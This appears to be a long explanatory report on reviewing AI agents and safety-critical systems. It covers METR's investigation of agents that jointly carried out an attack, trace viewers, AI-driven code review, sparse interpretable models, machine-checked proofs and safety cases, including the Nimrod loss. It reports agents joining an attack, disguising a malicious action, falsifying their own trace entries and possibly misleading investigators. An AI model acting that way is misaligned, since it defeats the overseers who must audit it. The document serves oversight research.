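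Random sampling showed the investigators that their first set of traces was incomplete. By their second visit, OpenAI had given them about 285 traces, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random, and 15 concerned the attack. They could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of these, and a more thorough search by OpenAI found six. Most of the relevant activity was therefore missing. After METR reported this, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 traces selected by a simpler and broader search. In a new sample of 100 messages, an analysis agent traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to an agent in the set. A sample of 100 revealed the first gap because so many traces were missing, but it would probably not reveal a gap of only a handful.

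### Charts of the incident

One of METR's charts has a line for each agent, coloured to mark when the agent found the message board, first wrote on it and joined the attack. A reader can see at once that agents arriving after the attack was under way joined it very quickly. This would be hard to notice by reading the messages in order, because the evidence is spread over hundreds of traces. Other charts plot the number of messages per hour for each topic.

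These charts depend on estimated times. The traces recorded roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action, so the investigators estimated those times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the method by hiding known times, one at a time, and predicting each from the others. Across about 139,000 predictions, the median error was about 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. METR points out that known times tend to cluster, which makes predicting them easier than estimating the unknown ones.

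A language model sorted the messages by topic. It could not reliably tell two of the topics apart, so the investigators merged them. The resulting chart is less detailed but less likely to mislead.

Charts like these help reviewers answer questions about hundreds of agents at once, but they are no use for finding a single message, because it adds only one to an hourly total.

### Errors in the summaries

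METR describes several mistakes by its analysis agents. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of traces.

In a more worrying mistake, the analysis agent did not make clear that another agent had been deceptive in giving a malicious action a harmless-sounding description. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose trace it was reading. A summary written from that viewpoint can describe the events accurately and still lead a reviewer to overlook them.

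An early sweep for deception also missed that some agents had falsified entries in their own traces. The investigators discovered this in follow-up work and ran a new sweep, which led them to 96 affected traces, about 7% of the total, but still missed a case they knew about. The falsified entries they saw were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would be hard to detect. A better summary or a complete reading would not help a reviewer if the record itself were false.

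GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it misled them on purpose. They noticed no instance of this but were not confident that they would have. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential material from the report, though METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes a removal. METR is less sure of its account than it would be for an incident simple enough to investigate by hand. It also thinks an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

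### Trace viewers

During their first visit, the investigators had analysis agents build tools to help them find their way around the traces. Other reviewers can use a ready-made trace viewer, such as Docent, from the research organisation Transluce. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* describes it as a set of tools to summarise, cluster and search traces. A typical search, based on an example in Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, goes like this:

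1. The user writes a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that do not exist, and if so, why.
2. A language model answers the question for each trace separately.
3. A further step groups the answers, for instance by root cause.
4. The user opens a group and checks the evidence behind it.

The answers can include citations, which appear as clickable links, according to Transluce's *Search and Clustering*. However, each step can cite only the items that it received directly, according to Transluce's *Docent Agent*. A statement about a group of answers may therefore link to the answers, which are also generated text, and the reviewer has to go back another step to check the statement against the traces.

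The wording of the question matters too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used Docent on 2,184 traces, with GPT-5 as the judge. The researchers started with simple questions and revised them repeatedly, usually until each one spelled out a full decision tree.

Reviewing each trace separately works for questions about a single agent, but it can miss problems that several agents cause together. For example, one agent might switch off a slow test while another releases every change that passes the remaining tests. Each trace looks reasonable by itself, and only someone who reads both can see that untested code is reaching customers.

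A viewer from the UK AI Security Institute makes such connections easier to find. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it on a run in which an AI agent launched sub-agents 79 times to help it write a research paper. The viewer puts the main agent's activities, the launches, the human operator's messages and other events on one timeline, and the user can follow any label back to its source.

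A prototype map shows how the agents shared files, with an arc from the agent that wrote a file to each agent that later read it. The software found 922 connections, but the map draws only 159 of them, covering four files. Drawing fewer arcs is sensible because people read dense node-link diagrams badly, but a reviewer must then decide which files to include. An arc shows only that the second agent opened the file, not that it used what it read.

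Language models supply many of the labels in the viewer. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of the outputs. Pilditch and colleagues stress that this agreement does not measure accuracy. A model that misunderstands a category can give the same wrong label five times, so someone would have to compare the labels with those of human experts to check accuracy. A missing label is also weak evidence that the agent did not do something. Only two outputs were labelled as forming hypotheses. The agent may have rarely formed them, or the model may have overlooked some because each output could have only one main label.

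### Tests with users

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement. Its viewer, VibeTrace, draws a trace as a branching tree and marks errors in red. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about parts of traces, five with the tree and five with an ordinary text log.

| | Tree | Text log |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95% | 76% |
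| Average time per question | 44 s | 100 s |

This is direct evidence that a diagram can help people follow what an agent did and find where it went wrong. But the researchers were testing their own tool on short extracts, and they told people what to look for.

Before building the tool, Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who questioned whether the agents' closing summaries were reliable. In a later trial, one user saw three errors in a long trace and relied on the agent's own closing summary to explain their cause. That may have been reasonable, but safety reviewers should worry about this habit.

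Smaller studies suggest the same. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about traces in an average of 90 seconds with a new interface and 145 seconds with an existing one. In one task in *AgentStepper* (2026), three of the five people with the tool found the bug in an agent program, compared with one person in the control group. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), six people looked for errors in the failed runs of a team of only five agents.

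Generated summaries have a weaker record than these pictures, as the audit of the three saboteur models showed.

### Code at twice the rate

Code written by agents usually needs review before it becomes part of a product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

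Total volume grew to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The pull requests were also longer. The median rose from 35 changed lines to 61. At SmartBear's rate of 400 lines an hour, the time needed to read one developer's monthly output rose roughly from

21.2 × 35 / 400 ≈ 1.9 hours

to

44.3 × 61 / 400 ≈ 6.8 hours

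The company coped mainly by having software do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. If those percentages have the same baseline as the volume figures, the number of such pull requests rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32 / 11 ≈ 9).

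Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues call the share that developers merged into the code essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. They take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. A steady merge rate is also weak evidence of quality if merging has become easier. The figures are even weaker evidence of safety, because a fault that is dangerous only in rare conditions could stay in the code for years before anyone had a reason to undo the change that introduced it.

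The study measured how many pull requests received an automated review, not whether those reviews helped people find faults. It also covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI. Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source teams, reports that most pull requests made by people working with AI received no explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories run by AI developers and similar organisations. It puts the human review rate at about 80% for pull requests with no sign of AI use, and typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of it. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

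### Checking what a summary leaves out

A language model that reads a record for a reviewer may misread the one message that matters, or group it with harmless messages under a harmless label.

Links to the source help a reviewer check what the summary includes. To estimate what it omits, people have to read some of the material the model did not flag. Suppose a sweep flags 2,000 of 63,000 messages, and people confirm that 1,500 are relevant. They then read 300 random messages from the other 61,000 and find three that the sweep should have flagged.

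missed messages ≈ 3 / 300 × 61,000 = 610

detection rate ≈ 1,500 / (1,500 + 610) ≈ 71%

Reading the sample at 30 seconds a message takes two and a half hours, plus time to look up context. Because the sample contained only three misses, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 92%, so a larger sample would be worth the effort. METR used its random samples of 100 messages to check whether it had all the traces, not to measure how much the sweeps missed.

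A company can check automated code review by having people read a random sample of the pull requests that no person has reviewed. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Reviewers can also repeat an automated check with a model from another developer, although both models may miss the same problem.

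Random samples, like the slice audits at Darlington, will probably miss a single fault. One of METR's sweeps looked for agents that tried to warn people about what was happening. It found between three and six examples, and in all of them the agent briefly considered giving a warning but did nothing. If six of 1,300 traces contain such an example, a random sample of 100 traces has a 38% chance of including at least one. Reading those 100 traces would take 5,000 hours at the rate used above.

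Reviewers have to rely on a search to find anything very rare in the record, and they can test that search by planting realistic examples in a copy.

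## Models and specifications built to be readable

Nobody designed ordinary language models or the records of AI agents to be easy to read, so reviewers have had to build tools for reading them. Another option is to build something readable from the start. Researchers at OpenAI have trained small language models with so few internal connections that people can draw every step behind some of their answers. Safeguarded AI, a British research programme, plans instead for people to read a model of the world and a statement of what counts as safe, while a machine checks the proof that a system meets that statement.

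### Removing most of the connections

In an ordinary, or dense, model, each neuron connects to thousands of others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which most of the weights are zero, so most of the connections are absent. Their design closely follows GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The training text was Python code written by other language models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

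After each training step, the software keeps the largest weights in each part of the model and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

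The researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of parts that can do the task without help from the rest of the model:

1. The software puts an on/off switch on every node. A node is a neuron or one of the channels that carry numbers between the model's parts.
2. A node that is off still gives out a number, but always the same one, its average over the training text. It can't respond to the prompt.
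3. The software adjusts the switches to make the errors and the number of nodes as small as possible together.
4. It keeps the smallest set that meets a fixed standard, roughly equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of 86%.

An edge in the circuit is one surviving weight between two nodes. Across the tasks, circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted its training text equally well.

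### A circuit with nine edges

One task is to close a piece of quoted text. In Python, text that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit works like this:

1. In the model's first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another neuron gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.
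2. In a later layer, the attention mechanism uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the other neuron's number to the end of the text.
3. The sign of that number determines which closing mark the model predicts.

| Opening mark | Detector | Type | Copied to the end | Predicted mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | positive | positive | positive | double |
| Single | positive | negative | negative | single |

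The complete drawing has 12 nodes and 9 edges, or 21 elements by Störrle's count, fewer than the 30 to 60 he recommends. If the average ratio of 16 held for this task, a dense model's circuit would have about 144 edges.

Unlike an attribution graph, this circuit covers every prompt in the task, and its edges are the model's own weights rather than those of an approximate copy. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that the circuit still works when researchers remove the rest of the model, and that the model fails at the task without the circuit.

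That test is good but incomplete. It holds the unused nodes at their average, and Gao and colleagues found it much harder to pass a stricter version that lets those nodes take any value they have in ordinary text. The circuit's main parts also have other functions. The quotation task uses nine of their 41 edges to the rest of the network, so a reviewer who wanted to know everything these parts can do would have to trace the other 32.

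The researchers picked tasks that looked simple and interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. OpenAI says large parts of the computation in these models remain unexplained.

### Predicting a mistake from the drawing

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or, when the list is inside another list, two. The model produces a signal at each opening bracket, averages it over all the text so far, and uses a high average as a sign of a nested list.

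Anyone who understands this can see how it might fail. The averages below are invented, with a threshold of 0.07.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | simple |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | nested |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | simple (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | nested (wrong) |

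Gao and colleagues tried both tricks on the real model, and both worked. Long nested lists also fooled dense models of similar ability.

The researchers predicted the fault from the drawing before they saw it happen, and nobody had planted it. That is stronger evidence for the method than the small size of the circuits. But a misplaced bracket is much less serious than a safety hazard, and the people reading the drawing had built the model themselves.

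### Whether a small model says much about a large one

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from zeros scattered among them. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues say that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones.

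Most of their experiments used models with eight layers and 2,048 channels. A model of that shape has about 400 million weights, counting the zeros (8 × 12 × 2,048²). The researchers say that keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge.

The main objection is that readable circuits for quotation marks may be of little help in understanding the behaviour that worries reviewers. In a comment on leogao's forum post announcing the work, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale. He presumed that the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals would involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

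Gao and colleagues largely accept this. They do not expect to interpret a leading model completely, or to train one that is readable from the start. Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people would need automated help to read them. Reviewers would then have to trust another model's account of the circuit, as they do with automatically labelled attribution graphs. On pessimistic assumptions, some behaviour may have no simple description.

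They reply that small models could still show researchers what to look for. If sparse and dense models use similar circuits, a catalogue of circuits from sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's main model of 2020, could guide the study of larger models. The bracket trick gives this some support because it also worked on dense models, though those were small too.

They also propose connecting sparse and dense models directly. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" at each layer that translate the activity of one into the activity of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation type from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. Both experiments used four-layer models.

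A bridged model might cover only a narrow subject, such as deception or refusal. Gao and colleagues suggest that this could be a valuable tool for safety cases, since it would take less work than explaining everything a model does, but they have not tried it. A reviewer would also need evidence that the sparse model had captured the mechanism the dense model uses to deceive people, rather than a different mechanism that produces the same answers.

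The follow-up work so far concerns individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests explanations of single weights in sparse models trained on code and on simple stories, with dense models for comparison. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had explanations that passed, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. This suggests that the readable circuits were not isolated cases. But one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation that is correct for one kind of text may be incomplete for another.

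### Leaving the proof to a machine

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme does not require anyone to read the inside of an AI system. Its current plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), starts from how fast AI now produces software. Nora Ammann, the programme's director, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program by itself, which would take human engineers an estimated two to 17 weeks. By comparison, the Darlington inspection took about a year to cover some 20,000 lines.

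Suppose an AI system writes a controller for a water tank that overflows at 100 cm. Once a minute, the controller checks the water level and closes the inlet valve if the level is 70 cm or more. The work in this example divides as follows.

| Item | Content | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| World model | An open valve adds at most 5 cm a minute. With the valve closed, the level does not rise. | People |
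| Specification | The level never reaches 100 cm. | People |
| Certificate | The level always stays below 75 cm. | Machine |

The machine confirms the certificate in four steps:

1. The tank starts below 75 cm.
2. From any level below 70 cm, the water rises by at most 5 cm before the next check, so it stays below 75 cm.
3. From 70 cm up to 75 cm, the valve is closed and the level does not rise.
4. 75 is less than 100.

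These steps cover every possible sequence of events in the model, however long the tank runs. Someone had to find the 75 cm figure, which is easy here, but finding its equivalent for a power grid can be very hard. Ammann's plan is to have AI do that search and to keep the checker small. The AI doesn't have to be honest or careful, because a sound checker will reject any bad certificate it proposes.

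Proofs of this sort have held up outside the laboratory. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which mathematically verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. She adds that proof has historically scaled poorly to larger systems, and she hopes AI will change this.

### String diagrams and separate checks

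The people who check the world model must be able to read it, and the programme hopes that diagrams with exact mathematical rules will make this possible. In one type, the string diagram, each box is a process, and each wire, or string, carries one kind of thing between processes.

```
  level       ---[ Gauge       ]--- reading ---[ Controller ]--- valve setting
  temperature ---[ Thermometer ]--- reading ---[ Alarm      ]--- sound
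```

In algebra, ∘ joins processes so that one feeds the next, and ⊗ places them side by side. Someone could write this system row by row,

(Controller ∘ Gauge) ⊗ (Alarm ∘ Thermometer)

or column by column:

(Controller ⊗ Alarm) ∘ (Gauge ⊗ Thermometer)

A law of the algebra makes the two formulas equal. Both have the same diagram, so its reader never has to apply the law. A computer can also work directly with the diagram, but not with an informal sketch.

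The rules for joining boxes let people or machines check the parts separately. Suppose the gauge is accurate to within 2 cm and the controller closes the valve at any reading of 68 cm or more. At a true level of 70 cm the reading is at least 68 cm, so the valve closes in time and the earlier certificate still holds. One team can test the gauge while a machine checks the controller's code. If the owner later fits a cheaper gauge accurate only to within 10 cm, the valve may stay open until the level reaches 78 cm, and the water may rise to almost 83 cm, which is still safe. The controller has not changed, so only the new gauge and the arithmetic need another check.

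As with the shared battery, this works only if the diagram includes every way the parts affect one another. No wire runs from the temperature to the valve, so in this model temperature cannot affect the valve. Someone who knows the equipment has to say whether the real valve sticks in freezing weather.

Ammann's plan relies on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things combine. String diagrams, circuit diagrams and several other kinds of diagram follow its rules, so she expects that one underlying language could represent them all and let engineers join models made by different specialists. According to ARIA's list of *Safeguarded AI* theory projects, the programme has funded 22 projects on this mathematics, of which 15 are still active. Two of the 22 concern string diagrams, one active and one closed.

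### CatColab and its users

The Topos Institute, a research organisation, makes a web tool called CatColab for building such models. Ammann lists it among the work that her programme draws on. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) gives an example with grass, rabbits and foxes. The user first makes a small model of any predator and its prey, in which more prey leads to more predators and more predators lead to fewer prey. The user then imports that model twice, once for rabbits eating grass and once for foxes eating rabbits. The version that Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) describes can draw how the parts fit together:

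```
  Grass ---[ Pair ]--- Rabbits ---[ Pair ]--- Foxes
```

A reader who has understood one pair only has the four connections left to check. An ecologist would have to judge whether grass recovers from grazing the way rabbits recover from foxes, since neither the drawing nor the software can show this.

CatColab also handles Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. It can check whether an arrangement of tokens can be reached from a given starting arrangement. If the tokens stood for trains and the places for sections of track, a reviewer could check whether two trains can ever be in the same section.

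In January 2026 the Topos Institute wrote that CatColab had only just become ready for serious conversations with experts from other fields. That month, mathematicians met researchers and practitioners from epidemiology, public health and other fields at a workshop summarised in the American Institute of Mathematics' *Formal scientific modeling*. The Topos Institute's *Extending mass-action semantics, Part 1* (2026) explains how one conversation there led to a new feature. Hosgood (2026) argues in *Why build a categorical model?* that building such a model is useful but complex, and considerably easier with the right tools.

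These contacts with possible users do not measure how well anyone reads the models, and Ammann's plan does not report such a measurement either. The obvious test would be to plant mistakes, such as a missing connection, in a CatColab model and in the same model written as equations or text, then compare how many mistakes people find in each. Experience with TCAS II is a reason to run this test early, because Leveson's group was comfortable with logical formulas until the reviewers rejected them.

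### From power grids to cybersecurity

Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could control systems such as energy networks under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checked its actions.

ARIA has changed much of this. David Dalrymple, then the director, says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop specialised ones, so ARIA cancelled that work and moved its £18 million to the tools. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely.

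The programme's applications have moved to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that eight projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. The change should bring results sooner. Software is an easier subject than a power grid or a hospital because its behaviour is more exactly defined, so success with software would not show whether people can judge a model of either.

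### A correct proof about the wrong world

Reviewers can rely on a proof about the water tank only if the model's assumptions about the tank are true. If the model assumes that the level can't rise while the valve is closed, but rain leaks in through the lid, the tank can overflow even though every step of the proof is correct.

The specification can also be wrong. A controller that never opened the valve would satisfy it, but the tank would run dry. An AI system that searches for any controller with a valid certificate might well find that one first. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests because the proof must cover every case. That is true, but a valid proof only shows that the controller meets the specification, which may not describe what people need.

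Ammann acknowledges that as machines take over the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The workload may also shrink less than the plan suggests. In the Darlington redesign, the documents took much longer than the proofs, so automating all the proofs would have saved the smaller part of the work.

Her plan addresses this in several ways. Modellers can use a range when they are unsure of a number, so the tank model might allow for up to 10 cm of water a minute from all sources. Software can look for unusual cases and hidden assumptions and show them to reviewers. For example, it might flag a permanently closed valve, and the owner could immediately say whether that is acceptable. These tools would improve reviews, but reviewers can only correct assumptions that the software or a colleague points out.

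The programme also plans to monitor systems while they run and raise an alarm when observations do not fit the model. If rain raised the level by 1 cm a minute with the valve closed, the monitor could detect the rise, which the model rules out. If the rise began at 75 cm, the operator would have 25 minutes to act.

The monitor would not catch every fault. If the gauge stuck at 60 cm, the controller would keep the valve open. The monitor would raise no alarm, because the model requires only that the level rise by at most 5 cm a minute while the valve is open, and a steady reading meets that condition. With water coming in at the full rate, the tank would overflow eight minutes after the gauge stuck.

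## Diagrams of the safety argument itself

The owner of the water tank now has a machine-checked proof, a monitor and perhaps some reviewers' comments, but still has to decide whether to switch the controller on. In nuclear power, military aviation and some other industries, the people responsible base this kind of decision on a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the argument in a safety case concerns the use of a system in a given context.

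Engineers correct the faults that reviewers find, or the person responsible signs to accept the remaining risk. If reviewers find nothing, whoever writes the safety case can cite the review as evidence that no serious fault remains.

### Goals, strategies and evidence

Some engineers draw the argument instead of writing it out as a report. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a popular way to do this, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes the result as a tree-like "goal structure". Its main elements are:

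| Element | Content | Usual shape |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim, such as "the brakes work in the wet" | Rectangle |
| Strategy | The reasoning that breaks a claim into smaller ones | Parallelogram |
| Solution | A piece of evidence | Circle |
| Context | The conditions under which a claim applies | Rectangle with rounded ends |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes as true without support | Oval marked A |

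A rival notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, uses similar elements under plainer names.

Here is an invented argument about the software for a pump that cools a reactor, with the shapes replaced by words:

```
Goal 1: The pump software is acceptably safe to use
 |   Context: version 3, at one plant
 |
Strategy: deal with each listed hazard in turn
 |   Assumption: the list of hazards is complete
 |
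 +-- Goal 2: The software cannot stop the pump while the reactor is hot
 |    +-- Evidence: experts reviewed the diagrams and found no serious fault
 |
 +-- Goal 3: The software cannot run the pump dry
      +-- Evidence: test report
```

The drawing looks complete, but the step up to Goal 2 is weak. The evidence would be just as true if the experts had spent ten minutes on last year's diagrams. The argument needs three more claims before the review can support the goal:

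```
Goal 2: The software cannot stop the pump while the reactor is hot
 |
Strategy: argue from a review that found nothing
 |
 +-- Coverage: the experts checked every way the software could stop the pump
 |    +-- Evidence: a list of those ways, with a reviewer's name beside each
 |
 +-- Fidelity: the diagrams match version 3 of the software
 |    +-- Evidence: a comparison of the diagrams with the code
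 |
 +-- Detection: the experts would have noticed a serious fault
      +-- Evidence: the share of planted faults that they caught
```

Review reports often leave all three claims unstated. An audit of one slice, like the one at Darlington, supports the coverage claim only for that slice. A blind audit of a model with a planted flaw supports the detection claim, at least for flaws of that type. All three claims have to hold, because even the best reviewer can't see a connection that the diagram leaves out.

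### What a second review adds

Suppose the experts catch 70% of serious faults. The plant's owner hires a second group, equally skilled, to review the same diagrams. If the two groups' misses are unrelated, the share of faults that both miss is

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

If both groups miss the same kind of fault, the second review finds nothing new and 30% of the faults remain.

Most pairs of reviews probably fall somewhere between. Suppose that a fifth of the serious faults are invisible to anyone working from these diagrams. To reach 70% overall, each group must be catching 87.5% of the others (0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7), and two reviews leave

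0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 21%

| Reviews | Faults left if misses are unrelated | If a fifth are invisible to everyone | If all misses are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% | 30% |
| 3 | 3% | 20% | 30% |

In the case shown in the middle column, a third review of the same diagrams is nearly worthless. The owner would gain more from a different kind of check, such as reading the code or walking around the plant.

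Even a 9% chance that a serious fault survives both reviews may be too high for a reactor. If the software started with ten such faults and each is missed independently, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%.

The owner could try to estimate the detection rate by comparing the two groups' lists. Suppose each group reports 14 faults, and ten are on both lists. Each group has then caught ten of the 14 faults that the other found, so the estimated detection rate is 71%. The estimated total is 14 × 14 / 10, or about 20 faults, of which the groups have found 18 between them. This method assumes that the two groups' misses are unrelated. If the diagrams also hid five faults from everyone, both lists would be unchanged, but the true total would be about 25 and the true detection rate about 56%. Planting faults avoids this problem only if some of them are the kind that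 diagrams hide, such as a connection that exists in the code but not in the drawing.

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

According to the report's executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. Manufacturers had fitted the duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979 and installed the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

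*MASSC Issue 3*, a British military manual on safety cases for aircraft, adds that there may have been no technical failure. The valve that let the fuel out and the duct that ignited it both worked as designed. They were dangerous because they were close together, like the fan motor and pump electronics that shared a cabinet in the earlier example. A reviewer who looked at either part alone could have passed it.

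The safety case was the best chance to consider them together. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team prepared it, and the defence company QinetiQ served as independent adviser. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. He called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish".

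It failed on all three claims in the pump argument. The manual describes these failures of fidelity:

| According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and put out a fire in that part of the aircraft | No such system existed there |
| The duct was in use only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and was missing from some parts |
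| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

The first of these errors was especially harmful because a reader who believed the aircraft could put out such a fire had less reason to ask how one might start.

The safety case also failed to identify that fuel from the valve could run back along the fuselage and leak in near the duct, although this had already happened in the fleet during refuelling. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire at the duct, was both open and unclassified, and the project team later classed it as "tolerable".

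The people checking the work were also unlikely to notice these problems. QinetiQ's representatives approved it without having read any of the manufacturer's reports, and the project team did not read them carefully. The aircraft nominally had an independent second review, but that review had a detection rate of zero in the terms of the calculation above.

Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Those years were real evidence, but about different conditions, because the permanent refuelling equipment was only about half that old and the aircraft had flown much more heavily since the late 1990s.

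He also concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. He had the benefit of hindsight, but H73 was already on the list, so investigating it required no unusual foresight. People who flew or maintained the aircraft could also have corrected several rows of the table in an afternoon.

### Drawings that cover a wall

In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the Nimrod safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Very few people at the fleet's home base knew that the safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

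Haddon-Cave thought military safety cases in general were far too long. Consultants padded them to justify their invoices and to give them a "thud factor", and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He had seen GSN drawings several yards long and warned that people find "a false comfort in complexity".

He also warned about GSN's starting point. The top box claims that the system is safe, and everyone working on the drawing looks for support to put underneath it. Nothing in the notation prompts them to look for reasons the claim might be false. He therefore recommended the name "risk case", and agreed with two safety specialists at the University of York that such a document should argue that the risks are under control and list where they are not.

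One of the two was Tim Kelly (not the Kelly who worked on the Darlington inspection). Kelly warned of an "illusion of pictures", in which elaborate, colourful diagrams make their makers and readers overconfident, in an article that Haddon-Cave recommended. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, reprints the warning in its guide for inspectors.

Kelly also described a drawing in which the goal "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" is supported by a reference to the hazard log. On the Nimrod, such a branch would have looked finished in the drawing, and a reader would have had to open the log to find that 40% of its entries were open.

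### Drawn arguments and written ones

Engineers developed graphical notations because safety arguments in free text can be unclear and badly structured, so people may not share the same understanding of them. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) describes these problems and says the main benefit organisations get from GSN is better comprehension. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) reports that companies typically still use free text, although people find it hard to locate anything in a large case written that way.

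Interviews with practitioners give the diagrams moderate support. In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), four participants said that the graphical form was easy to understand. Of the 19 people in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 17 had used a structured notation such as GSN and 13 had used written narratives. Many liked the notations, but four had complaints, including one who felt that rules about matters such as context and packages distracted people from the premises and the reasoning.

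These are opinions, and readers can misjudge their own understanding, as some students did when they tested features of the TCAS II notation.

In an experiment, one group could review a GSN drawing and another the same argument in structured prose, with the same flaws planted in both, such as a hazard that no goal deals with or a test report on an older version of the software. The number of flaws each group found would matter more than the number of questions it answered correctly about the argument's contents.

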